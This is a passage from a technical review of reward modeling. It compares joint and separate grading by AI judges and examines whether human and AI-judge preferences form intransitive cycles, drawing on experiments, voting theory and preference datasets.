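|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 92.4% | 79.8% | 70.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
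| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5% | 80.2% | 49.1% | 39.3% | 72.1% | 71.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 77.6% | 75.1% | 54.4% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.8% |

Joint grading was better on math and code for three of the four judges, which fits the mechanism in the tank example. It was worse on the hard chat questions for all four. This may be because direct comparison also makes superficial differences, such as a more confident tone, easier to notice. Landesberg cites earlier research in which pairwise comparison amplified judges' biases.

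On MT-Bench, a second set of human preferences, joint grading beat separate grading by 3.6 points with GPT-4o and 6.4 with Mistral-7B, but was slightly behind with the other two models. Separate grading's lead in the RewardBench totals therefore doesn't show that it is better in general.

GPT-4o reached its highest RewardBench accuracy, 90.5%, when asked only which answer was better, without grades. The three smaller judges' accuracy fell to between 49% and 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that using a second answer well requires a stronger model.

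### Choosing between equals

A judge that compares answers usually names a winner, even when the answers are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 pairs of strong answers and repeated each judgment 50 times. When the judges scored each answer separately, the two scores in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. When they compared the answers, they still usually chose a winner, and 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same pair.

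Yagubyan concludes that a judge comparing two answers can pick a winner even when there is no real difference between them. That may be true for some pairs, but GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10, which random guessing would almost never produce. The judges may have detected small real differences or had a consistent bias. GPT-4o-mini favored answer A on 21 of the 29 pairs, perhaps because of the answer's position or because GPT-4o-mini had written it. Without human labels for these pairs, the experiment can't separate good judgment from bias.

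Guessing between answers with equal scores can distort a comparison of methods, depending on how the test scores ties. If a tie earns half a point, breaking ties with coin flips doesn't change the expected accuracy. Guessing therefore can't explain Landesberg's result.

*MENLO* counts a tie as wrong when people preferred one of the answers. Replacing the judge's ties with coin flips would raise accuracy by half the share of pairs that only the judge ties, minus the share that both the judge and people tie. For example, if only the judge tied on 36% of all pairs and both tied on another 3%, guessing would raise accuracy by 15 points. Fewer ties could therefore account for much of the rise in preference accuracy, even if the judges got no useful information from the second answer. The better match with human grades is harder to explain this way.

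### Extra computation

A pairwise judge often writes out its reasoning, while a standard scalar reward model produces its score immediately, so comparing the two mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of joint reading. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) separates them by training pairwise judges with and without reasoning on the same data. On RewardBench's math and code questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 79.5% to 90.0% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and from 90.9% to 98.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. All of these judges read both answers, so joint reading can't explain the difference. The gains are about as large as the 8 points that Dong, Xiong and colleagues found for joint over separate reading.

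A strong scalar model can do equally well on these questions. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores each answer alone without written reasoning, reached 98.1% on the math and code questions and 94.3% on RewardBench overall, compared with 91.2% overall for the larger reasoning judge. But when each model had to choose among 32 answers to competition math problems, the reasoning judge chose a correct answer 89.8% of the time and the scalar model 56.3%. The models differ in training data, starting model, reasoning and joint reading, any of which could have contributed to this gap.

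Written reasoning doesn't always improve separate grading. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning made judges' grade probabilities more concentrated, which discarded information about slight preferences. When they averaged grades, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons across separate and joint grading. In a test on 300 prompts, Landesberg found that asking a judge to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%. The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model*, by contrast, were trained to reason with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

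The joint scorer in *You Only Judge Once* used less computation than the separate scorer, so extra computation can't explain the result. The joint scorer processed each image or video once for all the responses, while the separate scorer processed it again for each response. With four responses, the joint scorer was up to 3.9 times faster. A separate scorer could save much of this time by storing and reusing its representation of the prompt.

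### Learning from contrasts and then reading separately

A model may also learn from pairs of answers during training and then read one answer at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter judge and six yes-or-no criteria, including factual correctness and safety. For each labeled answer, another model wrote a version with as few changes as possible that reversed the label. A third model checked each pair in both orders. The judge trained on single answers and pairs, but graded only single answers in the test.

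Adding the pairs raised the average macro-F1 from 87.9 to 90.4, with gains on all six criteria, including a rise from 94.5 to 97.7 for correctness. Training on the pairs alone gave 75.9, barely above the untrained judge's 74.5. The pairs also added new text to the training data, so contrast may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that some of the benefit of comparison doesn't require a joint model at the time of judging. Bradley-Terry training already contrasts two responses in its loss, so a developer could add minimally different pairs to a scalar reward model's training data.

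### An experiment to isolate cross-attention

A cleaner test would keep the data, starting model and training budget fixed and change only how information from the two answers can meet. Researchers could train three versions of one language model:

- **Separate:** each answer's tokens can attend to the prompt and to that answer only. This is an ordinary scalar reward model.
- **Late comparison:** the answers remain isolated from each other, but a verdict position after both can attend to every token in either answer.
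- **Joint:** the verdict position stays the same, and the tokens of the second answer can also attend to the first.

All three versions would use the same loss on the log-odds score, and the two with a verdict position would average the score over both answer orders. If late comparison beat separate scoring, the likely cause would be the information lost when separate scoring reduces each answer to one number. If joint reading beat late comparison, the model would be benefiting from reading one answer in light of the other. Each version would need to be trained with its own attention pattern, because blocking attention only at test time would give the model a pattern it hadn't been trained on.

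The test should pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, using questions with checkable answers. A perfect scalar reward then exists, so cycles and context dependence can't contribute to the joint model's advantage. If matching passages helps, that advantage should grow with the amount of text the two solutions share.

A further control would test whether the second answer helps only as a reference point. The model would score A next to a third answer, C, and then score B next to the same C. If comparing these scores worked as well as reading A and B together, the benefit would come from seeing another answer to the prompt, not from finding the line where A and B differ.

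## Are human preferences intransitive?

Some people choose in cycles when researchers design the options to produce them, but researchers disagree about how many people do. A majority can also have cyclic preferences when every member ranks the options consistently, although surveys of voters almost never find this. The cause of a cycle matters for reward modeling because several scalar rewards together can represent a cycle that comes from combining the preferences of consistent people.

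### Tversky's experiments

Tversky asked whether a researcher could produce reliable cycles on purpose, not whether preferences are transitive in general. His first experiment used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

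Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to follow the threshold rule, taking the larger prize when two gambles were neighbors in the table and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a pretest and kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. For six of the eight, the majority choices across pairs formed a cycle. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. By Tversky's test, the violations of transitivity were statistically significant for five people.

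The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 fitted the pattern with the original gambles. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and 8 did when the prizes were lower and only 10 cents apart.

The second experiment asked students which of two college applicants they would admit, given scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky used a pretest to select 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores to each student's apparent threshold. The students' choices were cyclic in 30.7% of all triples of applicants. Tversky estimated that random inconsistency alone would have produced 19.9%. No student had noticed the cycles. One who saw the record said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but found the threshold rule reasonable when Tversky explained it.

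### A changeable person can look intransitive

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of preferences* that a cycle across repeated choices does not show that a person is ever intransitive. In their example, a student repeatedly offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The adviser always picks the nearer place, but teaches in a different building on each of three days, Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The adviser's ranking is consistent within each day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines the choices from all three days.

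They therefore test whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices. The person may switch between rankings in any proportions, but every single choice must follow one of them. Any ranking that puts i above j and j above k also puts i above k, so

P(i,k) ≥ P(i,j) + P(j,k) − 1.

Under the triangle inequality, someone who chooses i over j 90% of the time and j over k 90% of the time must choose i over k at least 80% of the time. Choosing i over k only 70% of the time violates the inequality, even though it creates no cycle. With five or fewer options, a mixture of rankings can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities if and only if every triangle inequality holds.

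For three options, the condition also limits how strong a cycle can be:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

The three shares in the adviser's cycle are each two thirds, so they add up to exactly this limit of 2. In a cycle of three 90% majorities, the shares add up to 2.7, so no mixture of consistent rankings can produce it.

Two of Tversky's participants illustrate the test. The one described above chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85%, so a mixture of rankings requires a over e at least 30% of the time. The participant chose a over e in three of 20 choices (15%) instead of the required six, a shortfall that could easily be chance. Another participant chose a over d 60% of the time and d over e every time, but a over e only 25% of the time, well below the required 60%. The critics' test, which considers all the inequalities together, found a clearly significant violation only for this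 second participant among the eight (p = 0.01). One other participant was borderline (p = 0.05).

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also examined 107 data sets from other experiments, each of which pooled the choices of many people. Only four violated the condition significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students and no pretest, using an updated version of the original gambles and two new sets. One student violated the condition significantly, in two of the three sets.

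The pooled data are weak evidence about individuals. If half the people in an experiment have preferences that cycle in one direction and half in the other, every pair splits evenly and the data pass the test. The new experiment is better evidence because it tested each student separately. But 20 choices per pair may not be enough to detect a moderate violation, as the first participant's figures suggest. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly generated violations, but real violations may be smaller.

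### Later evidence for intransitive individuals

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalyzed Tversky's gambles experiment and four replications, with 116 people in all. They compared models that allow cycles with models that don't. In one of the models that allow cycles, the log-odds of choosing the larger prize depend on how many steps apart the two gambles are in the table:

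s = a₀ + a₁ × (number of steps).

For the participant who chose e over a 85% of the time, the estimates were a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. When two neighbors are compared, the model therefore gives the option with the larger prize a score of 1.54, which means it is chosen 82% of the time. When a is compared with e, the score for a is −1.40, which means a is chosen 20% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the four differences of 1.54 between neighbors would add up to 6.16, so this person would choose a over e 99.8% of the time.

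For 27 of the 116 people (23%), the best-supported model violated the triangle inequalities, so no mixture of consistent rankings could reproduce its predictions. For another 15, it produced a cycle that such a mixture could also produce. The 116 include 26 people whom the original researchers screened out after a pretest and never tested further. One of the 27 violations came from the 18 people in the critics' own experiment, and the remaining 26 came from the 98 people in the other four studies.

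The two sides can disagree about the same choices because their methods measure different things. The critics test whether the data are strong enough to reject every mixture of rankings, and for Tversky's participant with the 15% figure, they are not (p = 0.34). Ranyard and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. For this participant, the model with the step formula predicted the choices far better than the mixture of rankings did.

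The cycles were also partly predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used people's choices in one set of trials to predict who would have a cycle in another. Of the 29 people they expected to have a cycle, 20 made choices that strongly supported a model with one, compared with 5 of the 31 they expected not to. This makes random error an unlikely explanation, but someone who switches between the same few rankings would be just as predictable.

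On balance, the evidence suggests that some people really have intransitive preferences among these gambles. The 23% figure is weak evidence of how often people judge texts intransitively, because Tversky chose the gambles to produce cycles and found fewer cycles when he spaced them differently.

Majority preferences can be transitive even if some judges' preferences are not. Suppose 23% of judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, while the other 77% rank the answers A, B, C. Everyone then prefers A to B and B to C, and 77% prefer A to C. There is no majority cycle, although the shares violate strong stochastic transitivity. If the other judges instead split evenly on every pair, the majority preferences would form a cycle, with a 61.5% majority on each pair.

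### Three consistent labelers and a cyclic majority

Majority cycles among consistent people, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, can arise when each person cares about a different quality. Suppose three labelers judge three answers to a question about a medical test. The first cares only about accuracy, the second about clarity and the third about tone. They give these scores:

| Answer | Labeler 1: accuracy | Labeler 2: clarity | Labeler 3: tone |
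|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Labelers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labelers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labelers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The arithmetic is the same as in the adviser example, with labelers in place of days.

If each person's preferences are transitive and the three majorities in such a cycle are equal, those majorities can't exceed two thirds. A scalar reward model therefore loses much less accuracy on this cycle than it would on a cycle with 90% majorities. At the two-thirds limit, the best scalar ranking agrees with 56% of individual labels, and a perfect joint model agrees with 67%.

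Cycles are uncommon with only three answers, even if people rank them at random. Three labelers can combine their rankings in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues simulated a larger population by dividing it at random among the six possible rankings, and found a cycle about 6% of the time.

### Why cycles become almost certain in theory

Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of labelers, three or more, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that labelers draw their rankings independently from a Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight λ. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. The result also assumes that the weights stay between two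 fixed positive limits.

The chance of a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses because the responses can be divided into separate groups of three. Under the Luce model, the rankings within one group are independent of those within another, and each group has at least some fixed chance of forming a cycle. The chance that no group forms a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of groups. With three labelers and equal weights, each group has a 5.6% chance, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 15% for nine responses and 84% for 99. The true figures are higher because cycles can also form across groups.

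The small number of labelers is essential to this result. In the whole population that the Luce model describes, the share of people who prefer i to j is

P(i,j) = λ(i) / [ λ(i) + λ(j) ].

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with r(i) = log λ(i), so a scalar reward fits the population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel of labelers can differ from the population. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, then 67% of the population prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. A panel of three has a 2.5% chance of producing a cycle, but a large enough panel would almost never produce one. Dong and colleagues say the chance of a cycle rises with the number of labelers, but in the theorem it rises with the number of responses, with the number of labelers fixed.

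A reward model usually has to predict the preferences of people outside the panel. Under the theorem's assumptions, a joint pairwise model that reproduced the panel's cycles would be fitting sampling noise, and the correct scalar reward would predict new labelers' choices better.

The theorem also assumes that people rank as randomly as in the Luce model, where a labeler who likes one concise answer is no more likely to favor another, whereas real people have tastes that apply across answers. The result depends on the limits on the weights too. If no weight is more than nine times another, no majority in the population can exceed 90%, which rules out sets where nearly everyone rejects some answers as plainly wrong. Wider limits weaken the guarantee for any given number of responses.

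A cycle among the answers ranked 40th to 42nd may not matter to a developer who wants the best answer, since it doesn't affect the winner. But under the same assumptions, a second theorem by Liu and colleagues shows that the chance that some response beats all the others by majority falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labelers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it. Cycles therefore become likely at the top of the list too, though more slowly than elsewhere. This result again concerns the majority of a small panel. In the population, the response with the highest weight beats every other. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few responses.

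### Why cycles are rare in elections

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in voter surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella used the ratings to work out how each respondent would vote between any two.

Each of the 212 parliamentary elections had a party that could beat every other. Among the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle at the top, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those far from winning, and found cycles in five of 8,099 sets (0.06%), about a hundredth of the rate in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

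The large number of voters in each survey, about 1,700 on average, explains only part of the difference. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (2002), Regenwetter and other colleagues found that samples drawn from election surveys in Germany, France and the United States rarely contained cycles either.

Voters' preferences have a structure that random rankings lack. Suppose party B is between A on the left and C on the right, and nobody ranks B last. Everyone who prefers A to B must then rank the parties A, B, C. If they are a majority, A also beats C, which rules out the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Swapping A and C in the argument rules out the opposite cycle. Real voters follow this pattern only loosely, but Barbaro and Kurella found that voters were much less likely to rank center parties last.

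The Dutch election of 2017 shows how this structure prevents cycles even when the margins are tiny. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle. But only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the ranking that favors both reversals. Most changes in the sample that make one reversal more likely therefore have no effect on the other or make it less likely.

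This is strong evidence that majority cycles are rare among parties, but the same may not hold for answers to a prompt. Two or three underlying dimensions were enough to describe voters' ratings in 83% of the elections, while answers can differ in many ways, such as accuracy, length, tone and format. Answers sampled from one language model may also be nearly equal in quality, which brings the majorities closer to even. The surveys also can't show whether individuals are intransitive, because ratings always give a transitive ranking.

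### Several scalar rewards instead of a joint model

When a cycle comes from mixing consistent people, a model can represent it with one scalar reward per person or group. If group k makes up a share w(k) of the judges and has the reward rₖ, the preference probability is

P(i,j) = Σ w(k) / [ 1 + exp(−(rₖ(i) − rₖ(j))) ], summing over the groups k.

The three labelers' scores give an example of a cycle. If we weight the labelers equally and multiply their scores by 5 to make them nearly certain of their choices, the formula predicts that 66% prefer A to B, 66% prefer B to C and 66% prefer C to A. The network still reads each answer separately and returns three numbers for it, so a model can represent this cycle without reading two answers together.

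The same approach works for a single judge who applies different criteria on different occasions, with one reward per criterion. Tversky analyzed a person who compares two options feature by feature, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. He proved that with three or more features, such preferences are transitive only if every conversion is linear. The formula above has the same mathematical form, with groups in place of features, and each group's contribution to the majority is a nonlinear function of its reward difference. Mixing three or more groups must therefore produce cycles for some combinations of rewards.

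The directions of the majorities alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether a cycle comes from disagreement between people or from the way each person compares options, but the sizes of the majorities sometimes are. A mixture of scalar rewards obeys the triangle inequality, however many groups it contains, so the three shares around a cycle can't add up to more than 200%. The threshold rule can produce a cycle with shares of 75%, 75% and 90%, which add up to 240%, so a model of that rule needs feature weights that change with the pair.

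By this test, the choices among three legislative districts in Bower and Balzano's study don't require context dependence. A population would give exactly the reported majorities of 100%, 67% and 70% if 67% of people ranked the districts A > B > C, 3% ranked them A > C > B, and 30% ranked them C > A > B.

Fitting separate rewards requires knowing who made each choice or which criterion they applied. A dataset with one anonymous comparison per prompt gives a developer little basis for separating the groups. A joint pairwise model can learn the overall preference probabilities without this information, but it can't recover the groups from them. For example, if half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Separate rewards would let a developer give each half its favorite answer.

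If everyone has to receive the same answer, the developer must still decide how to combine the rewards. With the three labelers in the table, averaging their scores gives a three-way tie, and majority voting produces the cycle again.

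## How much intransitivity do language-model comparison datasets contain?

No reliable estimate exists of how often people's preferences among answers to the same prompt form a cycle. Most datasets of human preferences could not contain a cycle, and the others usually have too few votes per pair to tell a real one from chance. AI judges are easier to study because researchers can ask them about every pair. The more consistent judges produce cycles in roughly 1% to 8% of triples of answers, compared with 25% if they chose at random. Much of this cycling seems to come from errors in comparing answers of similar quality, but some AI preferences have a stable structure that no scalar reward fits.

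### Which datasets could contain a cycle?

A cycle can appear only when judges compare several answers to the same prompt in a closed loop, so a dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain one. A dataset with many pairs per prompt can't contain one either if its labels come from scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between answers to 300,000 questions, or more than four per question. Nearly all of them come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, in which comment A is labeled as preferred to comment B if A has the higher score even though it appeared later. These labels can't form a cycle, even if the people who voted on the comments had cyclic preferences.

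Rankings have the same limitation. For one of the two benchmarks in *You Only Judge Once*, annotators ranked eight answers to each of 240 prompts, so its data cannot contain cycles.

Even direct comparisons may contain few closed loops. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a dataset of 4,030 jokes in which each joke appears in 14 pairs and five people judged each pair. The dataset has 28,210 pairs, but random matching would give only about 400 sets of three jokes with all three pairs compared. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

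### Cycles between models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has collected many human votes on language models. Each vote compares two answers to one visitor's prompt, so the votes can't show a cycle among answers, although they can show one among models.

Condorcet's voting cycle can also arise when prompts take the place of voters. If judges rank three models' answers A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third, the models form a cycle overall. A scalar reward can still fit every judgment, because each prompt has a clear ranking. Conversely, if the answers form a cycle in one direction on half the prompts and in the other direction on the rest, the models tie overall and the totals show no cycle.

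In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and found that opposite votes on the same two models cancel 72% of the votes that have a winner. A single ranking of the models could easily produce this much cancellation, so the figure is not necessarily a sign of deep disagreement. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, for example, then 36 votes on each side cancel, which is 72% of the total.

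Votes within one language agreed much more. Small groups exaggerate this agreement, since some contain little more than 50 votes, and 52 scores can fit that few votes closely whatever the voters think. But rankings by language separated the models more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes, which suggests that language groups differ. Condorcet showed that groups with different rankings can produce a majority cycle, but we can't tell from the amount of cancellation whether these groups do.

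If cycles among the 52 Arena models were counted directly, many of those among closely matched models would be due to chance. The models form 1,326 pairs, so the 89,000 votes average 67 per pair, and a win rate based on 67 votes has a standard error of about six percentage points.

### How to tell a real cycle from noise

If three answers are equally good and each pair gets one vote, the votes can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so 25% of such triples form a cycle although the judges' preferences contain none. Extra votes don't lower this rate when the answers are equal, because the majority on each pair is still equally likely to favor either one.

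Answers of unequal quality can produce false cycles too. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, 60% of judges prefer A to B, and 60% prefer B to C, so 69% prefer A to C. The chance that three independent votes favor A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or about 0.11. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, also about 0.11.

The two directions are equally likely under any Bradley-Terry model, because the ratio of their probabilities is

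P(A,B) P(B,C) P(C,A) / [ P(B,A) P(C,B) P(A,C) ] = exp( s(A,B) + s(B,C) + s(C,A) ).

The exponent is the sum around the loop that Dong and colleagues use to measure inconsistency. It is zero for scalar rewards, so the two directions of a cycle are equally likely. A real cycle makes one direction more likely than the other, by 1.8 to 1 when all three majorities are 55%, 8 to 1 when they are two thirds, and 729 to 1 when they are 90%.

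This gives researchers a test that works with only one vote per pair. They can take three models that answered the same prompts and count how often the votes form each of the two possible cycles. The test allows rewards to differ from prompt to prompt, because the Bradley-Terry model makes both directions equally likely on every prompt. An imbalance that persists across many prompts is evidence against Bradley-Terry. The test assumes that the three votes on a prompt are independent, which may be false if one person casts several of them. It can also miss real cycles that run in different directions on different prompts.

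One direction around a cycle can be more likely than the other even when the majority preferences are transitive. If 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 85% prefer A to C, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is 1.6 times as likely as its reverse. A scalar reward can still fit these preferences exactly with a link function other than the logistic.

To confirm a particular majority cycle, researchers need many votes on the same three answers. For each majority to exceed one half by two standard errors, they need about 36 votes per pair if the true majorities are two thirds and about 400 if they are 55%. Dong and colleagues handle near-ties by giving a cycle less weight when its weakest majority is close to 50%. But this weighting requires a good estimate of each majority, which one vote per pair can't provide because every observed majority is then 100%.

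### The video judgments

The closest thing to a human estimate comes from the benchmark in *You Only Judge Once*, which contains answers from 19 models to 497 questions about videos. In about 94,000 comparisons, 1,116 crowdworkers chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. The researchers drew a graph for each question, with arrows from winning answers to losing ones, and removed arrows until no cycles remained. This removed 22% of the arrows, reducing the total from 57,998 to 45,036.

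The share of pairwise preferences removed to eliminate cycles differs from the share of triples that form a cycle. If the 19 answers to a question are in perfect order except that the worst beats the best, that one preference creates 17 cycles of three, and removing it eliminates them all. The preferences to remove were also chosen by a greedy procedure, which can remove more than necessary.

It is unclear whether the 12,962 removed arrows include opposed votes on the same pair. If two workers disagreed about A and B, the graph might contain an arrow in each direction. That two-arrow cycle would have nothing to do with transitivity. The 19 models and 497 questions give 84,987 pairs of answers, so the average pair received 1.1 judgments. If every pair received at least one, only about 9,000 judgments were repeats. Opposed votes could then account for at most about 9,000 of the removed arrows,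 and the other few thousand would have to come from longer cycles.

Noise alone could explain those longer cycles. With about one vote per pair, most arrows record one person's opinion. Suppose the crowd had a perfect ranking and the average majority was 75%. A quarter of the arrows would then run against the ranking, and removing them would eliminate every cycle. The 22% figure is therefore compatible with a population that has no cyclic preferences.

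These data would suit the test of cycle direction because the same 19 models answered every question. Without that test, we can't use the published totals to distinguish disagreement between workers from cyclic preferences.

The cleaning also limits what the benchmark can measure. The researchers sorted the answers to each question into a single ranking and drew four answers from it for the test, so a joint pairwise model can't earn credit for correctly predicting a cycle.

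### Should developers remove cycles?

A filter can remove cycles from training data even if its designers never look for cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained its main models on 26 million of them. People checked a small part of the data, while language models and scalar reward models filtered the rest.

The second stage of filtering covers tens of millions of pairs without human labels. It keeps a pair without further checks if the pair's label agrees with the current scalar reward model. Pairs kept this way can't contain a cycle, because they all agree with one set of rewards. Suppose the labels favor A over B, B over C and C over A, and the reward model ranks the answers A, B, C. The first two labels pass, and language models then review the third, so the cycle survives only if they confirm that label.

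There is good evidence that most of the discarded labels were errors. When the researchers reversed the labels of some discarded pairs and added them back, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. Its accuracy at predicting human votes from Chatbot Arena rose from 77.3% to 79.8%. If the original labels had mostly been right, training on the reversed labels should have made the model worse.

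But cyclic labels may be only a small part of the discarded data, and these results don't show whether correcting them helped. Testing a model on isolated votes can't directly show whether it has failed to represent a cycle. This kind of filtering also makes the remaining data poor evidence about whether people's preferences form cycles, because a scalar reward will fit the data once a developer removes the labels it can't fit. If two thirds of judges support each preference in a cycle, none of the three labels is a mistake, and which one the developer reverses depends on how the reward model happens to rank the answers.

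A developer could instead ask new judges to compare the same three answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same cycle would recur at most 12.5% of the time, a maximum reached when the three answers are equally good. If the cycle were real, it would recur 30% of the time with majorities of two thirds on each pair, and 73% of the time with majorities of 90%. Repeating the votes for a few hundred cyclic triples would give a rough idea of how many of the cycles are real, and would not require dozens of votes on every pair.

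The Skywork researchers acknowledge that a single reward model may not capture people's diverse and conflicting preferences. They also asked annotators to follow set guidelines for each pair, which makes the labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences.

### How often do AI judges produce cycles?

AI judges supply many of the labels in preference datasets, so their cycles can end up in training data. Studies count these cycles in different ways. Some report the share of triples that form a cycle. Others look for chains, in which the judge prefers A to B and B to C, and check whether it also prefers A to C. A cycle contains three such chains, while a ranking of three answers contains only one. If a share q of triples form cycles, the share of chains that fail is

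3q / (1 + 2q).

If coin flips decided every comparison, 25% of triples would form cycles, and 50% of chains (A beats B and B beats C) would be intransitive. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. If this is a share of chains, only 3.9% of triples form cycles.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI judges on pairs of models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. The judges compared answers within four sets of three models and saw each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% for every set, close to the rate that random choices would produce.

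Repeating the question doesn't show whether an AI judge's cycle is meaningful, because the judge can make the same mistake every time. For example, it might overlook a flaw in A only when A appears beside C. Many of the cycles Xu and colleagues found would probably recur, since they set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. GPT-4-Turbo's higher rate on similar models is consistent with such mistakes, since a small mistake can reverse a verdict only when the answers are close.

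Position bias makes such reversals more likely, even after researchers average the two orders. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge based on DeepSeek-R1 that chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments across both orders of the same pairs. Averaging gives this judge a preference close to 50% on almost every pair, so tiny differences decide the winner. Even if a judge picks the first of two equally good answers only 90% of the time, its averaged preference is about 36% as sensitive to small differences in quality as an unbiased judge's. Its preferences are therefore closer to 50%, where a small error can reverse the verdict and create a cycle. Xu and colleagues found that position bias contributed to intransitivity in their experiments but was not the only cause.

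Most of these cycles disappear when researchers compare whole models. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and found no cycles among 20 models, which form 1,140 triples. A few cycles appeared when the judge saw each pair of responses in one random order instead of both orders. A leaderboard can therefore be transitive even though its judge is intransitive on several percent of individual instructions.

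### Many documents, few cycles

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four AI judges compared every pair among eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but between a third and half of the documents had at least one. For fluency, one judge produced a cycle on two thirds of the documents.

Gupta and Kumar argue that the low overall rates hide widespread inconsistency. But each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even rare cycles will affect many documents. The table compares the coherence results with those expected if every triple had the same independent chance of forming a cycle.

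| Judge | Triples that form a cycle | Documents with a cycle, if independent | Documents with a cycle, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% |

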